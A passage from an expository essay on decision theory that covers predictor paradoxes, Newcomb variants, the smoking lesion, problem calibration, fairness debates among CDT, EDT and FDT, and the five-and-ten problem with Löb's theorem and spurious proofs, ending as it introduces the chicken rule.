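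The predictor can't solve the problem by allowing for the agent's contrariness and reversing its prediction, because the agent can reproduce the final prediction and defy it. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found the weakness in Scriven's assumption that the predictor and the agent can both do enough calculation at once. The predictor has to calculate what the agent will do, including the agent's attempt to calculate the prediction, and the agent has to reproduce the predictor's calculation. How much calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does.

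Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe this. If two programs each try to predict the other by running its code, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever produces an answer. If one of them has to stop early, the other may be able to finish. A predictor will be right if it finishes and the agent has run out of time, but it can only guess if it runs out of time itself.

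For any given agent, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict it, and for any given predictor, there could be an agent with enough to evade it. This does not imply Scriven's intended conclusion that some agent could evade every possible predictor. Giving the agent unlimited computing power would not help, because the predictor could have unlimited computing power too. If both could finish their calculations, Scriven's assumption would be true after all. Otherwise both would calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle.

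In a puzzle, Omega can predict a particular agent perfectly if it can do more calculation than that agent. But it cannot always deliver a correct prediction about every agent if one of them can run Omega's code to the end and then do the opposite of what Omega predicted.

### Repairing the statement

Newcomb's problem hides the prediction, which removes the contradiction for an agent that cannot reproduce Omega's calculation. Campolo wonders how complete the secrecy is, since an agent that notices itself leaning towards one box, and knows that Omega is reliable, has evidence about what Omega predicted. I think this evidence differs from a prediction written on paper because it disappears if the agent stops leaning that way, while the written prediction stays the same. The agent therefore cannot treat its final decision as a fixed prediction to defy, because defying it would change the decision.

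An announcement can also reveal something about an agent's choice without telling the agent how to defy it. In an example from Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, Santa has left two gifts, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. You are about to put a sticker on one of them, and an oracle who sees the future tells you that you will put it on the gift containing the toy. You may want to prove the oracle wrong, but you don't know which gift holds the toy, so you don't know where to put the sticker.

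If the predictor must show the agent something, its prediction can depend on what it shows, as Leong suggested in a comment on Campolo's post. Suppose that a person would choose N after reading "M", M after reading "N", and M after seeing a blank page. A predictor that knows all three facts can foresee the choice whichever page it hands over, but it cannot write down the letter that the person will then choose. In the notation above, the predictor knows f perfectly but cannot announce a correct prediction because f has no fixed point.

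In some stories, Omega's own action depends on finding a consistent prediction, so the author has to specify what Omega does if there is none. In Demski's example, Omega chooses your dinner from the dishes it predicts you will eat. Suppose it can cook fish, which you like, or pudding, which you do not. If you would eat either, you might get pudding. If you would refuse pudding and eat fish, Omega has to serve fish. Demski therefore advises refusing the dishes you dislike, even though Omega serves a dish only if you will eat it. If you would refuse everything, Omega's action is undefined until somebody adds a rule, and Demski suggests that Omega could serve nothing. A similar rule repairs Campolo's case. Omega writes a letter if that letter would come true and otherwise hands over a blank page.

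The dinner also depends on what you would do with a pudding that Omega will never serve you. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong handles this by describing the agent by its output on an input that represents the situation. A program can have an output for the input "Omega has served pudding" even if Omega never serves it, just as a calculator has an answer to sums that nobody types in. Omega looks up this output when it plans the meal. The description is consistent because it specifies how the program responds to a message, which need not be true.

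Demski thinks this is roughly right but finds the idea of an input troublesome, because an agent can also predict its action through its own reasoning, without receiving the prediction from outside. Leong's repair is therefore most reliable when the agent has a clear boundary and one can list everything that crosses it.

Game theorists have tried restricting the outcomes instead. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) considers players who all assume that everyone can foresee the outcome of the game. The method eliminates any outcome that some player would prevent if they foresaw it, and looks for one that the players will bring about because they foresee it. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) explains that this turns the apparent conflict between free choice and predictability into a search for a fixed point. The theory applies only to players who accept that if they had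 chosen differently, the prediction would have been different too, and Campolo's contrary person need not reason this way.

### When Death foresees indecision

Death in Damascus, where Death waits in whichever city it predicts the man will choose, involves no contradiction. Death keeps its prediction secret, and if the man goes to Aleppo and meets Death there, every condition of the problem is met. The problem noted earlier is that CDT seems to rule out both cities.

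In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz asks whether remaining undecided could be the solution. An option is stable if, once the man has settled on it, no other option looks better to him. Let dying have a utility of −10 and surviving 0. If the man is evenly undecided and Death has an even chance of guessing where he will end up, indecision is worth −5. Going straight to either city also looks worth −5 to him, since Death is equally likely to be in each. Neither city looks better to him than indecision, so indecision is stable.

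But indecision has to end in some action, and Death may be able to foresee which. The man is then certain to die if he stays undecided. He still doesn't know where Death is, so a firm decision to go to Aleppo seems to offer a 50% chance of survival. But once he decides, he expects Death to be in Aleppo and would rather be in Damascus.

| What the man settles on | Its value to him | Best alternative, as it then looks |
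|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −10 | Damascus, 0 |
| Damascus | −10 | Aleppo, 0 |
| Indecision that Death can foresee | −10 | either city, −5 |
| A coin that Death cannot foresee | −5 | either city, −5 |

Tossing the coin is the only stable choice. Scriven had observed that a randomiser cuts a predictor's chance of success to 1 in n when there are n options, so the coin gives the man a 50% chance of survival. EDT also recommends the coin, because −5 is better news than −10. Whether the problem has a stable answer therefore depends on whether the man can choose in a way that Death cannot predict, which the story usually doesn't specify.

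Without such a coin, Schwarz is unsure what to recommend. Perhaps every option is irrational, perhaps decision theory gives no answer, or perhaps it needs a backup rule. Schwarz then supposes that Death foresees the outcome of indecision every time but a firm decision only 60% of the time. A firm decision then gives the man a 40% chance of survival, and indecision gives him none. Telling him to pick a city is tempting, even though he will then think that the other city would have given him a 60% chance.

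Gallow objected in a comment that a fixed point must exist whatever one counts as an option. If indecision is a third option worth −10, the man can still reach a balanced state in which he gives Aleppo and Damascus a probability of one half each and indecision zero. But that state seems to be indecision itself, so the theory would both require and forbid it. Gallow concluded that indecision should not count as an option. Schwarz agreed but replied that a theory which recommends ending up undecided must still take into account that Death punishes indecision. This seems right, because the fixed-point theorem guarantees that a balanced state of belief exists but not that the man is safe in it if Death can foresee the outcome.

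### Whether Newcomb's problem is incoherent

Some philosophers have thought Newcomb's problem defective even though Omega hides its prediction. J. L. Mackie wrote that the situation, in its intended sense, "simply cannot occur". Richard Jeffrey at first accepted Newcomb problems as genuine but later compared them to Escher's impossible staircase. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, Slezak (2013) takes the comparison to mean that the problem is impossible as a whole even though each part looks sound. *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006) groups several such accounts as the "no box" view, which holds that there is no right choice.

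The blog post *Newcomb's problem is incoherent* (thiagovscoelho, 2026) gives a short version of the charge. Suppose you know that Omega is accurate, which choice you think is best, and that you will make that choice. You can then infer Omega's prediction, which you are not supposed to know in the problem. If you infer that Omega predicted one box, taking both seems better, so you change your mind.

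This argument does not show that the assumptions conflict. You need to be ignorant of the prediction while you deliberate, before you have worked out what is best. A CDT agent that settles on both boxes can infer that the opaque box is probably empty, but it still prefers both. An EDT agent that settles on one box can infer that the million is probably there, but if Omega is fallible, taking both would still be evidence that the box is empty. Neither agent has to change its mind. The argument applies only to an agent that uses EDT until it decides and CDT afterwards.

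In the post *against newcomb*, thiagovscoelho (2025) builds on the philosopher Terence Horgan's analysis, in which the chooser knows that the prediction will very probably match the act, and knows this independently of any evidence about which act it will be. The post argues that nobody can have such knowledge, because it would have to come either from knowing both the prediction and the act or from knowing a mechanism that links them. If the mechanism settles the act regardless of deliberation, there is no decision to make, and if it leaves the act open, the chooser cannot know that the prediction will match.

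The last step is doubtful. You can know that a good thermometer will match tomorrow's temperature without knowing the temperature or the reading. Similarly, 900 correct predictions in 1,000 trials are evidence that Omega will be right about you, but they don't show which choice you will make. Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, goes further and denies that any evidence could establish the predictor's skill. That is hard to accept for a predictor that is merely better than chance, since anyone could count its successes.

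Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, make a different argument, which they say applies however reliable the predictor is. In Newcomb's problem, you believe that Omega has predicted how many boxes you will take in your circumstances. Those circumstances include this belief, so describing them means describing the belief, which refers to the circumstances again, and so on. Maitzen and Wilson argue that a full description would be infinitely long, so nobody can understand the problem. Without the belief, you have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, and taking both boxes becomes trivially correct.

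But a description can pick out an event without listing everything the people involved believe. Omega could predict whether your hand will lift one box or two at noon tomorrow. You can understand that prediction, and know that the money depends on it, without spelling out your beliefs about your beliefs. Maitzen and Wilson accept that, by their argument, the conditions of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma are also incomprehensible, but others may take this as a sign that the argument proves too much.

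It helps to have a case that somebody could set up. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, require only that the predictor be "uncannily good", and even that is more than the problem needs. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, you have swallowed a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. You can see $10 in one box, and a second, opaque box holds either $1,000 or nothing. Your winnings go to your favourite charity. You faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill. The opaque box holds $1,000 today if you took only that box yesterday, and is empty if you took both.

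The predictor in this case needs only a record of what you did yesterday. With these sums, EDT recommends taking one box as long as people repeat their choice more than 50.5% of the time, whichever choice they made. CDT recommends taking both, because nothing you do today can change what you did yesterday. The two theories therefore disagree even without an infallible being, an announced prediction or an endless calculation. Anyone who wants to reject Newcomb's problem as incoherent has to find something wrong with this version too.

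## Checking that the agent can be in the situation described

Even a problem with no predictor can describe a situation the agent could never be in. This usually happens because the problem statement gives the agent beliefs about people like itself, and the way the agent chooses makes those beliefs false. The smoking lesion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms discussed in 1980, is the standard example.

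### The smoking lesion

In the story, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. The agent cannot tell whether it has the lesion. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) value smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. They suppose that cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Should the agent smoke?

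Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of them smoke, compared with 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 people, 180 with the lesion smoke and 20 do not, while 80 without it smoke and 720 do not. The chance of having the lesion is then 180/260, or 69%, for a smoker and 20/740, or 3%, for a non-smoker. An EDT agent uses these figures and refrains:

- smoking: a 31.2% chance of escaping cancer, plus the pleasure of smoking, worth about $312,500
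- refraining: a 96.4% chance of escaping cancer, worth about $963,500

A CDT agent uses the same chance of having the lesion for both acts, so smoking comes out $1,000 ahead whatever that chance is.

Now suppose that all 1,000 people want to smoke and reason by CDT. They all smoke, and 200 of them have the lesion, so a smoker's chance of having it is 20%. There are no non-smokers to compare them with, so the stated correlation disappears. It also disappears if everyone follows the EDT calculation and refrains. An agent that knows its peers reason as it does cannot believe the original figures. If it thinks others reason differently, it has little reason to apply the figures to itself.

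In *Coherent Care*, Demski recalls setting the problem aside for years because of this inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the problem gives an EDT agent false beliefs. Those beliefs would be accurate only if the people around the agent used a different decision procedure and the agent knew neither this nor its own desires. They call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

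### The tickle defence

The statistics can still hold if the lesion affects smoking by changing people's desire to smoke. Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it crave cigarettes, and that people without the craving slightly prefer not to smoke. If everyone reasons by CDT, those with the craving smoke and the others don't, which gives the original figures of 69% and 3%.

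But an agent that notices its craving already knows it has a 69% chance of having the lesion, and it learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette. An EDT agent with the craving therefore expects about $312,500 from smoking and $311,500 from refraining, so it smokes. This argument is the tickle defence of EDT, where the "tickle" is the craving the agent notices.

Philosophers disagree about whether deliberation breaks the correlation in this way. Some have argued against the defence using models in which an agent's beliefs about its own choice change as it deliberates. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the defence works once rational deliberation is properly understood, but calls the proposal modest. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the defence can also lead an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This is a drawback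 for anyone who likes EDT because it takes only one.

Agents who know their own beliefs and desires may still not know everything that links an act to its cause. *Impartiality and causal decision theory* discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's variant of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each prisoner might choose one option and accidentally carry out the other. The prisoners' tendencies to slip are correlated. Because the slips do not come from beliefs or desires alone, introspecting on those does not remove the correlation. Similarly, if the lesion sometimes made people light a cigarette after deciding not to, smoking would still be evidence of the lesion.

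Critics of EDT have a better example in XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein. A house may have termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out, and sends the owner a letter if exactly one of these is true:

- there are no termites, and the owner will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading the letter
- there are termites, and the owner will not pay

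An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. Yet owners who would pay have termites just as often as owners who would refuse, and they also lose $1,000 whenever they have no termites. The agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly and everything in the letter is true.

### Decision problems as functions

Demski proposes a general way to check whether an agent fits a problem. A decision procedure takes a "decision-point" (beliefs, preferences and a list of available acts) and returns an act. Many philosophers treat the decision-point itself as the decision problem. By that standard nothing is wrong with the smoking lesion, since an agent can believe the figures of 69% and 3% without breaking any law of probability.

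Demski instead defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a payoff. The function may involve chance. It can run the procedure on several decision-points and use the answers, but it cannot read the procedure's code. The smoking lesion then becomes a short program:

1. Give a person the lesion with probability 20%.
2. Run the procedure on the story's payoffs and the belief that smokers have a 69% chance of the lesion and non-smokers 3%.
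3. Decide at random whether the person gets cancer, with a chance that depends only on the lesion, and add up the payoff.

One can calculate that if the program is run many times with CDT inserted, everyone smokes and 20% of the smokers have the lesion, so the beliefs in step 2 are wrong. A problem is calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies match what happens when that procedure is inserted, so this version is not calibrated for CDT.

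Demski thinks it is unfair to misdescribe a situation to an agent and then blame the agent for its answer. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that telling an agent it is playing checkers when it is playing chess would reveal little about its skill at making decisions. EDT agents can face something like the smoking lesion with accurate beliefs, but the only way Demski found to arrange this was to give them a fairly unnatural internal design, which could be a reason not to build such agents.

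### Two versions of transparent Newcomb

Transparent Newcomb, in which the agent can see into both boxes, seems open to the same complaint. If Omega is perfect, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million will never see it. Demski still considers the problem well-defined. A commenter had the opposite intuition, that the agent has some freedom in the smoking lesion problem because the correlation is partial, but has none when Omega is perfect.

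Researchers first have to settle which problem they are discussing. *Coherent Care* states a rule based on what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, but parts of its analysis have the agent leave the small box when the large one is empty. One commenter objected that an agent facing an empty large box should obviously take both. That is right under the stated rule, but there is a different rule under which the agent should leave the small box.

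Let the small box hold $1,000 and the large box $1,000,000 or nothing. In the full-box version, Omega fills the large box if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large box full. In the empty-box version, Omega fills it if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large box empty. With a perfect Omega, the payoffs are:

| Policy | Full-box version | Empty-box version |
|---|---|---|
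| Always take only the large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Only the large box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both if full, only the large box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |

In the full-box version, the agent should leave the small box if it sees the million. If Omega makes a mistake and the agent sees an empty box, the agent should take the $1,000. In the empty-box version, the agent should be willing to leave the small box when the large one is empty, even though it would get nothing. This willingness ensures that it sees the million instead, and it should then take both boxes. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, so they get $1,000 in either version.

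The table lists a definite payoff even for the contrary agent in the last row, the agent that made an infallible Omega impossible in an earlier example. Omega had to predict what the agent would actually do in that example, but here it only has to work out what the agent would do on seeing one particular thing, whether or not the agent ever sees it.

### Two kinds of calibration

Demski offers two definitions of calibration, which differ in how they treat these hypothetical questions. Under observation calibration, each run of the procedure comes with an observation O, and the agent acts on that observation without any other memory. Its beliefs must satisfy

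P_agent(X) = P(X | O) for every event X,

where P is the probability that the problem generates with that procedure inserted. The agent's estimates of its payoffs must also be accurate. If O has no chance of occurring, the condition does not apply.

In the full-box version, Omega runs a CDT agent's procedure on "the large box is full", gets the answer "both", and leaves the box empty. The agent then sees an empty box and has accurate beliefs about it. Because the agent never sees a full box, the beliefs Omega supplied in the hypothetical do not count against the problem. Counterfactual mugging also passes the check. When the coin lands heads, Omega runs the procedure on "tails", but the beliefs it supplies match what happens when the coin does land tails. The smoking lesion fails because the agents who actually choose have false beliefs.

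Subjective-state calibration counts every run of the procedure, including those Omega uses for prediction. It requires the agent's beliefs to match how often things are true in the worlds where it has those beliefs. The full-box version now fails for CDT, because Omega runs the procedure with the belief that the box is full when it will be empty. Demski repairs this by having the agent believe only that it seems to see a full box, so that it knows it may exist only in Omega's prediction.

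This repair can change what CDT recommends. Suppose the agent wants the real agent to get money, and let q be the probability it assigns to being in the prediction. Leaving the small box gains the real agent at least $999,000 if the agent is in the prediction and costs it $1,000 if the agent is real, so leaving it is better whenever q is above 1 in 1,000. Half of all runs on "full" are predictions if the agent leaves the small box, and all of them are if it takes both. An agent with accurate beliefs therefore has a q far above 1 in 1,000, so even CDT recommends leaving the small box.

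Observation calibration favours UDT because it allows Omega to ask about situations that never arise, without requiring the agent to suspect that it is in a prediction. If we then score procedures by their average payoff over the whole process, the best choice is the one prescribed by the best policy, and UDT looks for that policy once it has the right prior. As in counterfactual mugging, an agent that has already seen the result can ask why it should accept that way of scoring.

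The other definition also has difficulties. If the number of runs varies from one world to another, someone has to decide whether to count worlds or runs. The same dispute arises in anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place among observers. Even a prediction that Omega makes and then ignores can change what the agent should believe. Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general, but is open to the idea that the two can express the same problems.

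### Advice for agents who do not know themselves

Some philosophers would reject both definitions as too demanding. David Lewis, in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), accepted that the tickle defence rules out Newcomb problems for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also apply to agents that are only partly rational. For example, someone who reads that 69% of smokers have the lesion, and cannot tell why they themselves want to smoke, still needs to decide what to do.

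Demski replies that nobody would deliberately design an agent with such a flaw, and that even an agent with poor introspection could learn about its own behaviour over time. This does not fully answer Lewis, since people often have mistaken beliefs about themselves and still need advice. On Lewis's view, the smoking lesion can legitimately be used to show what different theories advise a person with those beliefs, but that does not make it a good test of which theory produces better results, because false beliefs can make good advice turn out badly.

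### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

If an agent's own choice makes a description of its situation false, that might even count in the agent's favour. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Nate Soares describes an agent that can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit its brain and reverse its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. The agent believes that it takes the $100 only if the ray hits.

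An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1, and its belief turns out to be true. If it had initially believed that it normally takes the $100, it would have taken the $100, and that belief would also have been true. Both beliefs are calibrated, so calibration does not protect an EDT agent from a harmful self-fulfilling belief. A CDT agent takes the $100 whatever anyone tells it about itself, which makes the original description false.

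Soares thinks the purpose of decisions is to make bad outcomes contradictory. If a program compares its options and outputs the best one, it is contradictory to suppose that it outputs a worse one. On this view, a decision theory deserves credit if nobody can consistently describe its followers as ending up in a bad situation.

Leong objected that if the world and the agent are fully specified and deterministic, only one act was ever possible. The other outcomes were already inconsistent, so it is strange to say that the agent made them inconsistent. Leong also asked what distinguishes an act that the agent could have chosen from one that was never available. Demski answered that the available acts are the outputs on a fixed list, each of which the program evaluates. This identifies the options, but not what would follow from an option the program never takes.

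Leong earlier proposed describing an agent by its output for each input. This keeps much of Soares's idea but avoids the odd wording, which implies that someone altered what was possible. Some programs, for example, can never truthfully receive the input "you normally take the $1", because of how they would respond to it.

### What counts as a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. This excludes a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, but not Newcomb's predictor, who responds to what people choose, whatever their reasons. They suggest that functional decision theory (FDT) does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, if fairness can be defined precisely.

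Yudkowsky and Soares also point out an obstacle. Suppose somebody has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent may win. The game seems unfair to the FDT agent, even though the punishment depends only on the act. Testing the CDT agent against a copy of itself would be fairer, but they do not know how to make such a substitution in general.

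Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the phrase "depends only on" favours one side. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent does not control. If "depends" refers to evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT. Schwarz sees no independent standard by which FDT always does best.

In the full-box version of transparent Newcomb, whether FDT or CDT does better depends on how we score them. If Omega is right 99% of the time, 99 out of every 100 FDT agents leave with $1,000,000 and one finds the large box empty and takes $1,000, for an average of $990,010. Among 100 CDT agents, one leaves with $1,001,000 and the others with $1,000, for an average of $11,000. But if we compare only agents who see a full box, the CDT agents get $1,000 more.

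A commenter told Schwarz that nearly all the cases in which CDT does better are logically impossible. Schwarz replied that these cases can occur because the predictors in them are fallible. Schwarz would rather judge a theory by its results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, but admits that nobody can prove this is the right measure. Both kinds of agent can have accurate beliefs in these cases, so calibration does not settle the dispute.

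Another of Schwarz's examples raises the same difficulty as the copied agent. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT recommends having children, because if it recommended otherwise he would probably never have been born. A CDT agent with the same father can remain childless and have a better life, but he probably exists only because his father followed FDT. Anyone proposing a criterion of fairness would have to specify whether to compare agents with the same father or agents whose fathers followed the same theory as they do.

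### What a failure to fit tells us

When an agent does not fit a problem, a useful test is to replace its false beliefs with true ones. This works for the smoking lesion problem, where one can tell a CDT agent either that everyone smokes and 20% have the lesion, or that its craving means it has a 69% chance of having the lesion. In both cases the agent smokes and its beliefs are accurate. The original problem statement was at fault because it left out how the lesion affects people's choices.

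In Death in Damascus, the same test counts against the agent. A simple CDT agent always prefers the city it does not expect to choose, so no firm belief about its choice can be accurate. Soares's correspondent in the MIRI exchange suspected that the problem was inconsistent, because it prevents a rational agent from both predicting itself correctly and choosing the best response. Soares replied that this follows only if CDT defines the best response. An FDT agent can correctly believe that it will stay in Damascus, and staying at least saves the cost of the journey.

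A CDT agent can avoid the false belief by leaving its choice to a process that it cannot predict but Death can. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent can then pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give it a 50% chance of escaping. It declines because, although it knows that Death will find it, under CDT it ignores that knowledge and calculates as though it already had a 50% chance.

An agent doesn't deserve credit just because it can never face a particular situation. In Demski's dinner example, the agent that refuses pudding gets fish instead, which it prefers. A CDT agent facing a perfect Omega in the full-box version can never see the million, and gets $1,000 instead. Demski thinks that an agent's inability to be in the situation described is usually a good sign for its decision procedure, but allows for exceptions. Leong thinks it sometimes shows that the problem is badly formulated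 and sometimes provides a reason for or against a theory. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what the agent gets instead, in a problem where every agent being compared has accurate beliefs.

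## Telling a faulty agent from a faulty problem in the five-and-ten case

An agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It wants only money, and it knows its own program. The problem involves no predictor and no statistics about other people, and everyone agrees that the agent should take the $10. Yet researchers have written sensible-looking programs that take the $5, and others that cannot compare the two bills at all. The problem passes the earlier checks, so the program seems to be at fault, but some researchers think the problem itself has to be changed before it makes sense.

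### Dividing by zero

Suppose the agent has examined its program and is certain that it will take the $10. An EDT agent evaluates the $5 bill by asking what it should expect to get, given that it takes that bill. The probability of one thing given another is the probability of both divided by the probability of the other:

P(gets $5 | takes $5) = P(gets $5 and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0

An agent that is certain it will take the $10 cannot assign a value to taking the $5, so it cannot work out that the $5 would have been worse. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this happens to any agent that knows its own code and is certain of every mathematical fact, because the code's output is one of those facts. This agent still gets the $10, but an agent certain of taking the $5 would be unable to evaluate the $10 and would have no reason to change its mind.

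### A proof that makes itself true

An agent that reasons with proofs instead of probabilities never has to divide by zero, but it can go wrong in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs. The universe program, U, outputs 10 if the agent takes the $10 and 5 if it takes the $5. The agent program, A, works as follows:

1. Spend a long but limited time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
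2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

Programs can refer to their own code and to each other's through a standard technique called quining. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof that the $5 is better and so to take the $10.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let □P mean that the system can prove P, and let ⊢ mean "the system proves". Löb's theorem is then:

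if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that a proof of P would guarantee the truth of P, then it can prove P. It can therefore prove □P → P only for statements it can already prove, even though this formula merely expresses trust in its own proofs.

Now let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The second half looks plainly false, but the agent can prove P:

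1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The universe outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. P is therefore true if it has a proof. All this follows from the code of the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can establish □P → P.
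6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a misleading claim about an action that is true only because the agent does not take that action. Thinking longer does not help the agent, because the proof contains no error. Once the agent takes the $5, "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true, and so is "if A = 10 then U = 1,000,000".

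The 2019 post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes the flaw easier to see with an agent that can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. The agent kills itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. Löb's theorem implies that it does kill itself. The five-and-ten program contains a less obvious version of this rule, which nobody would write on purpose. If the program can prove that it will take the $5, it can also prove that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5.

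Löb's theorem can also help programs, so it is not itself the flaw. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) explains how it lets them cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would lead both to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and both cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that its proof system proves only true statements about the programs. As in the five-and-ten case, finding the proof makes its conclusion true, but FairBot is designed to respond to the proof by cooperating, while the five-and-ten program responds to its proof by taking the worse bill.

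Real programs can only search for proofs up to some limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, using a weaker assumption about proof lengths than earlier work did. This implies that two copies of a program similar to FairBot cooperate whenever their search limit is above some threshold. Levine lists the size of such thresholds as an open problem. It matters for the five-and-ten agent too, since an agent with a low limit might take the $10 only because its search ended too early.

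### Changing the agent and keeping the bills

Benja Fallenstein first noticed that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and Vladimir Slepnev worked out an example in the 2012 post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Slepnev's agent checks a proof supplied by a separate search program. If the proof validly shows that some act is best, the agent takes that act. Act 1 pays 5 and any other act pays 10. The search program looks for a proof that act 1 pays 5 and that any other act pays at most 5, and it finds one by the same argument as before. The agent correctly judges the proof valid and takes act 1, so checking proofs for errors does not protect it.

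Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, traces the fault to the comparison between acts. Slepnev's kind of agent has to prove something about every act, including those it will not take, and any claim of the form "if I take this act, I get this much" is true when the agent does not take the act. A satisficer, which takes an act once it has proved that the act is good enough, only needs a true claim about the act it takes. Suppose it requires at least 7. If it proved that taking the $5 would yield at least 7, it would take the $5 and get 5, so it would have proved a falsehood, which is impossible if its proof system is sound (proves only truths). But it can prove that the $10 is good enough, and take it.

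The satisficer's success is good evidence that the original agent was at fault, since only the program has changed. But the satisficer does well only because somebody chose a suitable standard. If it required a payoff of only 4, it might settle for the $5.

Fallenstein also considers realistic agents, which can rarely prove that any act is the best one. Even they face the same difficulty. A "meliorizer" takes a fallback act unless it can prove that another is better. It still has to compare an act it takes with one it does not, so the same spurious proofs can mislead it. The program in *Embedded Agency* is a meliorizer with the $10 as its fallback.

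### Short proofs and small doubts

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their program takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. A program that treated the two acts equally would search for a proof of what both yield, trying shorter proofs first, and then take the better act. In the simple universe above, this program takes the $10, because the proof of the real payoffs is very short.

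Slepnev's post explains why this is unreliable. Suppose the universe runs a long calculation before it pays the $10. A genuine proof has to work through the calculation, but a spurious proof can ignore it because it relies on the agent never reaching that point, so the spurious proof may be shorter. If the calculation instead ends in a payment of $0, the agent might correctly take the $5 because of a spurious proof, so a good choice doesn't always show that the agent reasoned well.

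Another suggestion is that no real agent can be certain of its act, because its hardware might fail. A little doubt does remove the 0/0, but Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why it is not enough. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%. The agent may also expect the wrong consequences from the act it doesn't take. Soares's agent turned down $100 because it expected to take the money only if a cosmic ray had hit its brain, so its estimate didn't reflect what taking the money would normally bring.

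In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 post *Decision Theory*, Gurkenglas proposed a more careful version. The agent always leaves an infinitesimal chance, ε, of taking the other bill, and looks for a proof of how its payoff depends on its probabilities. If it proved that the $10 was worth nothing, it would expect slightly less than $5 (5 − 5ε) but get slightly more (5 + 5ε), so acting on the false claim would no longer make it true.

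Garrabrant replied that this was no longer mere uncertainty, since the agent would really have to take the $10 now and then, and offered a harder case. Two agents with the same code each choose between the two bills, and both get nothing if they choose differently. An agent that ignores proofs about its own choice might still prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the $5, which would bring back the spurious reasoning. Gurkenglas answered that the twin has the same small chance of doing otherwise, so no such proof exists. That works if the agent assumes every copy of itself has this chance, but then it has to be able to recognise the copies.

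### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov's repair, which Slepnev reported in 2011, addresses the agent's self-knowledge with the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not perform some act. If it can, it immediately performs that act.

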